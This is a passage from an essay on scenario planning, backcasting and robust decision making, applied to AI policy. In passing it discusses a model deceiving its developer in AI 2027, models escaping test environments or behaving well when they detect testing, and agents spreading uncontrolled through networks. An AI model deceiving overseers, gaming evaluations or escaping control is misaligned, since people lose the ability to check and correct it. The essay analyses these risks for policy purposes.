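In the early 1970s the fixed element was growing demand for oil. Imports were rising fast in the United States, western Europe and Japan, and there would soon be almost no spare capacity. Wack's team looked at each exporting country. Iran would start to run down its reserves within a few years, so it would want higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump as much as its customers wanted. No exporter had both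 ample reserves and a use for the extra money. The planners concluded that prices would rise steeply during the decade, but they didn't know when or how far, or how governments would respond.

Many Shell managers still expected steady growth, so in 1972 the planners described what that would require in a "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find huge reserves in every oil region, producers would have to sell as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30 per cent chance of having the reserves needed. If only three regions had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3³, or under 3 per cent.

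The planners had tentatively expected the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the 1972 scenarios. The planners tried again in 1973 with scenarios that treated the price rise as certain, but some managers believed these scenarios only once the oil embargo began in October.

Shell (2013) counts its 1973 oil shock scenario as a success, but the company is judging its own work, and nobody can know how it would have fared without the scenarios. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. If so, the oil crisis is odd evidence for their value, because people were impressed that Shell had seen it coming. Other companies have found the method hard to copy. According to strategy+business, most companies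 that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them.

### The part of determinism that Wack accepted

Wack accepted that circumstances lead to some outcomes no matter who is in charge. He wrote of Iran's likely change of policy, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." His reasoning resembles Dafoe's explanation of why rivals adopt the same technologies. In both cases people decide, but their interests are strong enough that an observer can predict their choices.

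He argued that even when a price rise was certain, its circumstances and the responses to it were not. It could arrive in a boom or a slump, and West Germany might leave the response to markets while France turned to government controls. Shell could prepare for all of these possibilities even though it could not prevent the rise.

Wack also named the only two developments he thought could delay the price rise: the discovery of reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country able to use the revenue, or a seizure of control over the producers by consuming countries. People who say that AGI is inevitable seldom name what could delay it. But Wack ruled out both developments by judgement, and his confidence shows how easily "very likely" becomes "certain" once a planner has a convincing explanation. He himself warned that mistakes about the future come more often from poor observation than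 from poor reasoning.

Burt and Wright (2006), in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, complain that scenario planners have paid little attention to this half of Wack's method. The neglect matters for AI, where much depends on what planners treat as fixed. Everyone who will be 40 in 2045 has already been born, and a company that has published a model's files can't recall the copies. Both facts meet Wack's definition, but the arrival of AGI by 2035 doesn't, because no event has yet happened that leads to it as surely as rain leads to a flood. Computing power is only partly fixed, since data centres that are nearly finished will probably open, while those planned for 2032 still need investors who could change their minds.

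### A worked example

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), published by the British government's science office, GO-Science, sets out a standard procedure for officials. In the invented example below, a country raises half its revenue from taxes on wages, and its treasury wonders whether AI will make that impossible.

The treasury builds the exercise around deciding which taxes it should rely on in 2036. A broader question, such as "What will AI do to our country?", would give it no specific decision to test. GO-Science suggests looking at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty.

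**Planners list the drivers**, the forces that could change the answer. The treasury's list includes an ageing population, cheaper AI, the number of jobs AI can do without help, the location of AI companies, public hostility to automation and the price of electricity. A varied group should draw up the list, because tax officials on their own would probably focus on tax.

Officials place each driver on a chart by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Ageing is important and close to certain, since everyone who will turn 65 by 2036 is already at least 55, so pension costs rise in every scenario. GO-Science calls drivers that are important and uncertain "critical uncertainties". A planner who puts "AGI arrives by 2036" among the certain drivers has assumed the inevitability narrative, and no later step will remove that assumption. Anything the treasury controls, such as tax rates,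 belongs in the plans, not on the chart.

The treasury picks two uncertainties: whether AI mostly assists workers or replaces many of them, and whether the profits from AI are taxable at home or abroad. The two should be independent. "How capable AI becomes" and "how many jobs it can do" would make a poor pair, because two of the four combinations would hardly make sense.

The writers turn each of the four combinations into a short description of life in 2036, with a name that doesn't reveal which future they prefer. The treasury calls them Local Tools, Imported Tools, Local Machines and Imported Machines. GO-Science tells facilitators to steer groups away from utopias and dystopias by asking about the drawbacks of a pleasant future and the benefits of a grim one.

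Officials test their plans by imagining life in each future and rating each plan as robust, redundant (of little use there) or in need of modification.

| Plan | Local Tools | Imported Tools | Local Machines | Imported Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on wage taxes | Robust | Robust | Modify | Modify |
| Move towards sales taxes | Redundant | Redundant | Modify | Modify |
| Tax AI companies' profits | Robust | Redundant | Robust | Redundant |

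In the scenarios where machines replace workers, sales taxes need to change because people who lose their wages buy less unless the state supports them. A tax on profits raises little when another country has the right to tax those profits.

As early signs, the treasury decides to watch whether wage-tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy for two years running, and how much of the country's AI spending goes to foreign suppliers. It should set the thresholds now, because officials who have grown attached to a plan can explain away almost any figure later.

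The procedure keeps a group from planning for only one future, but the group considers only the futures defined by the two uncertainties it chose. In the treasury's exercise, for example, nobody would test a plan against a war that cuts off the supply of chips. GO-Science itself calls a single testing workshop "rough and ready".

### Starting from the end on purpose

In backcasting, a planner sets a goal and then works backward to find how people could reach it. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), building on Amory Lovins's work on energy policy in the 1970s. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed it for changes that take 20 to 100 years, long enough for people's choices to make a likely future unlikely. Mander (2008) contrasts backcasts, which describe how to get where we want to be, with scenarios that look forward from present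 trends to describe where we will be.

Suppose a government wants outsiders to be able, by 2040, to verify any pause in AI training (the dates here are invented). Planners work backwards from that goal. Inspectors would need access to large data centres by about 2038, so states would have to agree on terms by about 2035. States would be unlikely to agree without an inspection method that reveals no company secrets, and engineers would need to have tested one by 2031. That means paying for prototypes in 2027. GO-Science then has planners sort the steps by how much control the government has over each. It can fund the prototypes alone and has some influence over the treaty, but it can't sign on a rival's behalf. For the rival's signature, planners ask who controls the decision and what might persuade them.

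A backcast starts from a fixed end state, like an outcome-first narrative, but the planner openly chooses that end. A backcast can also fail. If testing of inspection methods can't start before 2033, for example, the planner has to give up the date or the goal. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* describes an attractive end and a few conditions for reaching it, but it includes no dated tasks for anyone, so a reader can't identify the step where the plan might fail.

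The weak point of backcasting is the choice of goal. The Mechanize founders would start from full automation and MIRI from a worldwide halt, and each could draw up a competent timeline. The method helps people who already agree on a goal, but it gives them no basis for choosing one, and a detailed plan can make a goal look more feasible than it is.

### Why detail is persuasive

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and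 suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

Adding a cause to a story makes it more plausible but less probable. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed story to be more probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance of happening. A reader who accepts each step may finish the story feeling about 80 per cent sure of the ending.

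Critics of AI scenarios sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the 33 per cent chance that all five steps happen as the chance of the ending. Suppose that when any of the steps fails, the same ending still comes about another way a quarter of the time. Its total chance is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 50 per cent. Wack's planners correctly predicted an oil shock even though they got the year wrong.

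Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. In his 1978 paper, he reported that people who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did. Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, residents of an American city either heard about the benefits of cable television or imagined enjoying them. About 47 per cent of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the others.

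Imagining an event makes it seem more likely only if the event is easy to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined catching it with concrete symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A scenario about AI could therefore raise or lower readers' estimate of the danger, regardless of the evidence. A scenario about a hacked power station may raise it, while one about an intelligence far beyond their own may lower it.

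### Do several scenarios open people's minds?

Planners write more than one scenario partly to counter these effects, on the theory that people who have seen four futures will be less sure of any one. The experiments only partly support this theory.

The notes to *Scenario Planning*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker, report mixed results from asking people for reasons. Asher Koriat and colleagues found in 1980 that people who had to write down reasons, even their own, often gave more accurate probabilities afterwards. But when Schoemaker asked people for reasons why an extreme outcome might happen, the range of outcomes they considered possible sometimes shrank, because they didn't believe the reasons they had produced. This fits Sherman's result and suggests that presenting the most dramatic scenario available may not loosen people's expectations.

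Tetlock found a different problem when he put political experts through scenario exercises about the futures of Canada and Japan. As they considered more possibilities in more detail, they raised their estimates for many of them, until the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded foxes, who had forecast better than the hedgehogs, were affected more. Each new story seemed plausible, and they forgot to lower their estimates for the others.

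Scenarios can widen people's judgement too little or too much. A group whose range has shrunk needs less extreme stories, while one that now finds everything likely needs to write down probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes and check that they add up to 100%. GO-Science's procedure doesn't include that check, because it treats scenarios as neither right nor wrong. This keeps participants from mistaking a scenario for a forecast, but it also gives them no reason to notice when their beliefs are inconsistent.

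### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, breaks most of the rules above. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published it in April 2025. It describes almost month by month how an imaginary American company automates its own research while China tries to catch up. Late in 2027 the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending the company keeps using it, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other the company switches to systems that people can monitor more easily, and a small group of people stays in control.

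The writers said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending either course. They wrote what seemed most likely for one period, then for the next, until they reached the catastrophic ending. They added the other ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios.

This makes *AI 2027* closer to a forecast told as a story than to scenario planning in Wack's sense. Both endings share every event up to the committee's decision, and advanced AI arrives in both. A government could use the scenario to test what it would do about a deceptive system, but not how well its plans would work if AI progress stalled. The title added to the confusion by naming a single year, which is easier to remember than a probability distribution. Most of the writers thought at the time that the key events would probably come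 somewhat later than 2027.

The blogger titotal criticised the calculations behind the dates. In one version of the model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can do takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, then n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so even an infinite number would take only five years. Ten doublings take about 39 months and twenty take about 53, so if today's systems could only do tasks about a thousandth as long (ten doublings behind), the model would delay the result by only 14 months. If every doubling took six months, the delay would be five years. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that progress speeds up, and hardly at all on what AI can do now. The forecasters disputed parts of the critique and have since built a new model.

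Other critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, objected to the whole picture. In November 2025 the two of them and several of the *AI 2027* writers published a joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if it were built soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that companies should be more transparent, that governments need more expertise, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside one company would be bad.

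The remaining disagreement was about whether and when strong AGI would arrive, which is a critical uncertainty in the sense of the treasury's chart. People who disagreed about this still supported several of the same policies. The statement is vaguer about costly measures, and the same people might not agree on a proposal to halt development.

### Official scenarios

The British Government Office for Science published AI scenarios for 2030 before the AI safety summit the government hosted in November 2023. It used five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how well safety measures work, how widely people adopt it, and how far countries cooperate. With two possible outcomes for each, there would be 32 combinations. The office wrote up five scenarios, ranging from one in which powerful systems behave unpredictably to one called "AI Disappoints". That last scenario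 now looks much less likely as an account of what AI can do, but it remains a fair warning about profits and productivity, which have moved more slowly.

An OECD paper of 2026 instead describes four futures for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are clear and easy to compare with evidence, but they differ mainly in the speed of progress. Wack thought scenarios did little for managers when they only put figures on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40. An official in a hurry could also settle on "continues" and treat it as a forecast. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* recounts that Wack considered forecasts dangerous because they are often accurate but then miss a major shift just when people most need to see it coming. The four scenarios also leave out what people do with the technology, which could lead a country to do well or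 badly at any of the four speeds.

Writers who reject inevitability can still overlook the scenario that comes to pass. The 2023 Lowy Institute commentary on utopian and dystopian visions recommended futures studies as a way to avoid presuming inevitability. It then reported signs that building ever larger models was reaching its limits, and developed two possibilities, a bottleneck in AI development and a collapse. It briefly acknowledged that AI might one day take control of the world's computers, but it did not work through the case in which progress continued.

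### Futures in which nobody objects

Jedlička finds a related gap in scenarios of gradual catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations could build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people at work, in culture and in government until institutions stop serving human interests. Both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička points out that people notice harm and organise against it, that others organise against them, and that countries respond at different speeds. Fear of a coming superintelligence might cause social upheaval before one exists, a possibility Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

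This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios are built, and the pauses of 2026 show such resistance inside the AI companies themselves. The criticism doesn't show that the endings are unlikely, though. In an invented example, an index of harm starts at 10 and grows by 20 per cent a year, reaching 62 after ten years. If opposition cuts the growth rate by two percentage points each year (20 per cent, then 18, then 16), the index reaches only 28 before it stops rising. But if society collapses when the index reaches 25, opposition only delays the collapse from the sixth year to the eighth.

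Kulveit and colleagues can also answer, much as Keller does, that opposition loses its force once employers and governments no longer need people. Jedlička's historical examples come from times when employers and governments still needed them. Neither side has specified how strong the opposition is at each stage or what gives it force, and a good scenario would have to include both.

### Putting people in the roles

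Role-play is one way to find out how people might respond. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares novels, books by experts, surveys, workshops and games as ways of exploring what AI might bring. Novelists have to entertain, so they favour extremes and robots with bodies. Experts argue carefully but mostly from one discipline, and their disagreements can leave readers unable to act. Surveys record what people think without recording why. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

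That conclusion led Avin and colleagues to develop *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, the teams decide what to research, what to release, and whether to compete or make deals, and facilitators work out the results. Because any team can leak a secret, reject a treaty or refuse to race, the game can produce reactions that the writer of a scenario might not have thought of.

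Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict how it will end. In 2002 Kesten Green described six real conflicts, disguised so that people wouldn't recognise them, and asked for predictions of how each had ended. People using their unaided judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, and experts in game theory 37 per cent. When people acted out the roles, the result matched what had happened 64 per cent of the time. However, these disputes had only a few parties and a short list of possible endings, unlike the future of AI as a whole.

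A 2024 paper on *Intelligence Rising* drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between teams were destabilising and that good outcomes usually needed cooperation between rivals. Many of them already believed this, and they relied on their own observations without a comparison group. The designers had also decided in advance which technologies players could develop, including very advanced AI. If every game offers a path to superintelligence, games that end there can show how players behave on that path, but not whether it exists in the real world. Running half the games with a hidden limit on what AI can do would show whether teams still race when superintelligence may be impossible.

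## Choosing policies when the future cannot be predicted

After writing scenarios, a government still has to choose a policy. Decision analysts usually give each future a probability and pick the policy with the best average result. This method works badly under deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. People who argue about AI disagree on all three: how training shapes a system's goals, how likely a disaster is, and whether a world in which machines do every job would be good.

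In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe robust decision making, a method for such cases that they developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. An analyst looks for a policy that does reasonably well in many different futures, mainly by trying to find futures in which it does badly. The method doesn't require everyone to agree on what will happen.

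### Breaking a policy and mending it

The analyst proposes a policy, runs it through a computer model under a wide range of assumptions, looks for the cases where it fails, then revises it and tests it again. She measures failure by regret, the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best available policy would have yielded there. Regret is a fairer measure than the result alone, because a bad result may come from a future in which no policy would have worked.

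Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century, using a model that divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. They started with 16 fixed policies, each of which made pollution per unit of output fall faster by a set amount in each region. They scored every result on four measures of human welfare, because people disagree about how much weight to give the environment and the South. Each of the 16 policies failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Mild policies did too little where the economy grew much faster than technology reduced pollution per unit of output, and a crash programme wasted money where the problem would have been solved without it.

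They then tried policies that set a near-term pollution goal and adjusted every year to meet it. One looked good until a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution cost the South about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the goal ruined its economy. So they added a "safety valve", which relaxed the goal whenever the annual cost passed 1 per cent of a region's output.

The safety valve policy still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Lempert and colleagues didn't ask experts how likely those 51 were. They calculated how likely the 51 would have to be before another policy became the better choice, and found that each would need to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the rest. That sounds reassuring, but the combined probability at that point is only about 510/(510 + 2,227), or 19 per cent. When they let the model include sudden technological advances,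 ten times fell to five, which works out at about 12 per cent. Someone could reasonably think the bad futures more likely than that. (They offered the exercise as a demonstration and made no recommendations about pollution.)

### Triggers set in advance

The safety valve made the policy an adaptive plan, in which a government decides now what it will do and what later evidence will make it change course. Lempert and colleagues borrow from an earlier planning method that divides such a plan into three parts. Shaping actions make a good future more likely, hedging actions limit the damage in a bad one, and signposts are observations that indicate the plan should change. A trigger is a signpost with a threshold and an agreed response.

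A government might, for example, forbid a company to train larger models if its current one escapes from a test environment in more than 1 in 1,000 trials (the figures are invented). A model that escapes at exactly that rate would get through 200 trials without an escape 82 per cent of the time, since 0.999^200 is 0.82. About 3,000 trials would bring that chance below 5 per cent. The rule therefore has to specify the number of trials as well as the threshold, and even then a model that detects it is being tested might behave well in all 3,000.

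Triggers also have to allow for delay. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months and the government took a year to respond, the ability would have grown eightfold by then, so the threshold would have to be an eighth of the level the government feared. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that adaptive governance depends on up-to-date information about what AI systems can do, and that policymakers should expect abrupt changes that spread quickly to connected systems.

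*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for the safety policies of AI companies, which tie decisions about a model to how dangerous it is. It acknowledges that these policies control a single company's releases well, but predicts that a crisis will lead to paralysis or improvisation without wider triggers, outside signposts and changes of course agreed in advance. A company can also rewrite its own trigger, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause. A trigger written into law is harder to change, which is a drawback if legislators chose the wrong threshold.

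Most of the recent work on AI recommends the method or borrows its ideas. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends rules for government use of AI that would work in several possible futures. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, by Mazarr and Agachi at RAND (2025), sets out six types of national strategy and some "no-regret" steps to take first. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using computers to generate thousands of scenarios. To do this well, analysts would need a model of how AI systems, companies and governments affect one another, and no such model has general support. Lempert and colleagues would treat that as a reason to test each policy on several rival models, though all the models could share the same mistake.

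### A regret table for AI

A small table can show the reasoning without a computer. Suppose a government is choosing among three policies and considers how each would perform in three possible futures. The payoffs are invented, and the regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and controllable | Fast and hard to control | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | −20 (25) | 25 |
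| Halt | 1 (5) | −2 (12) | 5 (0) | 12 |
| Proceed in steps, with a tested power to stop | 4 (2) | 7 (3) | 2 (3) | 3 |

If AI is fast and hard to control, halting scores 5 and accelerating scores −20, so the regret of accelerating is 25. A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret will proceed in steps. That policy never scores more than 3 below the best option, though it isn't the best in any of the futures.

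This result depends on the government being able to stop when it needs to. If it can't, and proceeding in steps has a payoff of −15 in the last future, the maximum regret of proceeding in steps rises to 20. Halting then has the lowest maximum regret, at 12, as it does whenever that payoff is below −7.

A government willing to use probabilities can compare average payoffs instead. Let p be the chance that AI is fast and hard to control, and let the other two futures be equally likely. The average payoff is 8 − 28p for accelerating, 5.5 − 3.5p for proceeding in steps, and −0.5 + 5.5p for halting. Accelerating is best when p is below about 10 per cent, halting is best when p is above about 67 per cent, and proceeding in steps is best in between. Two ministers who put p at 15 and 60 per cent could therefore both support proceeding in steps.

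If the power to stop failed, proceeding in steps would be worth 5.5 − 20.5p, which is never the highest value of the three policies. Accelerating would be best when p is below about 25 per cent and halting would be best above that, so the two ministers would want opposite policies.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about whether the United States has such a power. It reports four RAND exercises in which people played senior national security officials during a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, the players learned that AI agents were spreading out of control through the world's computers. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the compromised systems, and indicated that the country had neither worked one out nor built the means to carry it out. These were the opinions of players in two-hour exercises, and the scenario starts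 late, when AI has already spread and is hardest to stop. A power to stop AI would work better while a model was still inside its developer's data centres. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop its own training, but a government would have to stop several companies at once, including some that were unwilling.

Choosing by maximum regret alone has faults, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1950 and Lempert and colleagues repeat. The rule ignores how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate it by lying about how seriously they take a future. It can also give far too much weight to an unlikely disaster. For example, the government might add a fourth column to the table for a future in which AI is fast and hard to control and the power to stop fails. Proceeding in steps would then have a maximum regret of 20 and lose to halting, even if that future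 had a one in a million chance. Lempert and colleagues therefore look at a policy's regret across the full range of futures, then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision.

### Proposals that leave the end state open

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, favours resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks strategists pay too much attention to abundance and extinction, and too little to the many futures in between, where frequent accidents offset some of AI's large benefits. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whatever safety devices people install.

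Jackson argues that a resilient country can overtake one that got advanced AI first. In an invented example, one country gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while another starts two years later but loses only 1. The late starter catches up six years after the leader began, when both have gained 36 units, and then stays ahead. All four of Jackson's scenarios assume that AI brings sizeable benefits, and they leave out how the benefits and harms are distributed within a country. Resilience also helps least in the worst case, extinction, because recovery is impossible.

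Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a similar idea to national security. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. They say their strategy is neither a way to win the race nor a way to slow it. But a rival may see new countermeasures as a threat, and could respond by speeding up its own AI development.

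A government can also try to get protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools for attacking power grids will arrive in 2030 and good defences in 2033, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Getting the defences two years earlier cuts it to 5 per cent. Delaying both technologies by two years leaves the gap at three years and the risk at about 14 per cent, although people could use the extra time to work on the defences.

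This gives governments something useful to do even if they can't prevent a dangerous technology. But the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably makes them safer, but also easier to sell, which may bring the next generation sooner. Deciding which kind a technology is therefore still requires predicting which effect will be larger.

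Looking further ahead, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* that we aim for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers should climb to even if they don't know where they are going. A viatopia might have material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. It would also keep many different futures possible.

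MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which fixes an ideal end state and has a bad record, and with "protopianism", Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism can't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. It isn't clear that viatopia can either, because his list includes both abundance, which favors speeding up, and a low risk of catastrophe, which favors slowing down. One reader asked for examples where protopianism and viatopia would lead to different actions, but the essay doesn't include any.

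The same reader suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be enough to reach a viatopia. Another replied that markets without failures guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could be true even if billions stayed poor. The first reader agreed that redistribution would also be needed.

MacAskill wants to keep options open, but he also wants institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims can conflict, because a generation that built the wrong institutions would close off options for everyone after it. MacAskill leaves the destination open, but he writes that the transition to superintelligence "is beginning now", so someone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether would say that he has already ruled out the most important option.

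### When hedging is the wrong choice

Whoever chooses which futures to compare can determine which policy looks best. If the government leaves "fast and hard to control" out of the regret table, accelerating shows no regret. In a discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods accepts the objection about arbitrary choices but replies that researchers have found better ways to select scenarios. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because an analyst can remove an implausible one later but may never notice one that is missing. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) proposes that experts and the public develop solutions together. This helps if opponents of a policy can add the futures they fear, but the table will still omit any future that nobody has thought of.

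Robustness is also a preference, and not everyone shares it. Lempert and colleagues point out that entrepreneurs, or leaders who think their people have been wronged, may care more about a slim chance of a huge gain than about avoiding losses. A patient with a fatal disease could reasonably want to accelerate AI in the hope of a cure, even at odds a healthy person would refuse.

Hedging takes time, and the delay harms some people. In the table, proceeding in steps gives up 2 units if progress is slow and 3 if it is fast and controllable. These losses would be large if the units stood for lives that new medicines would have saved. Lempert and colleagues also warn that politicians can pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. A plan with no threshold, no date and nobody responsible for acting is probably a way of doing this.

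A hedge can also favour one side. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build the ability to regulate well later. This approach resembles proceeding in steps if they build that ability in time, but if they don't, they have in practice chosen to accelerate.

Choices that can't be reversed deserve more caution than their average payoff suggests. For example, a company may be deciding whether to publish a powerful model's files, which it could never recall. It puts the chance that the model is safe at 80 per cent, with a gain of 10 if it is and a loss of 30 if it isn't. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. The company could instead wait a year for tests that settle the question, at a loss of 1, and publish only if the model is safe. That is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7 on average, so waiting is better even though publishing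 now has a positive average payoff. But if a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime, waiting would not prevent the harm.

Someone with a strong enough case for one outcome should choose the policy that best suits it instead of hedging. MIRI's leaders put the risk of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in, and at p = 0.9 in the table halting is worth about 4.5, proceeding in steps 2.4 and accelerating −17. They would also dispute the payoff for proceeding in steps, because they doubt that lessons from weaker systems would apply to stronger ones. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent should accelerate. Both would be reasoning correctly from their own estimates, but nobody has shown that either estimate is reliable enough to be the sole basis for a policy.
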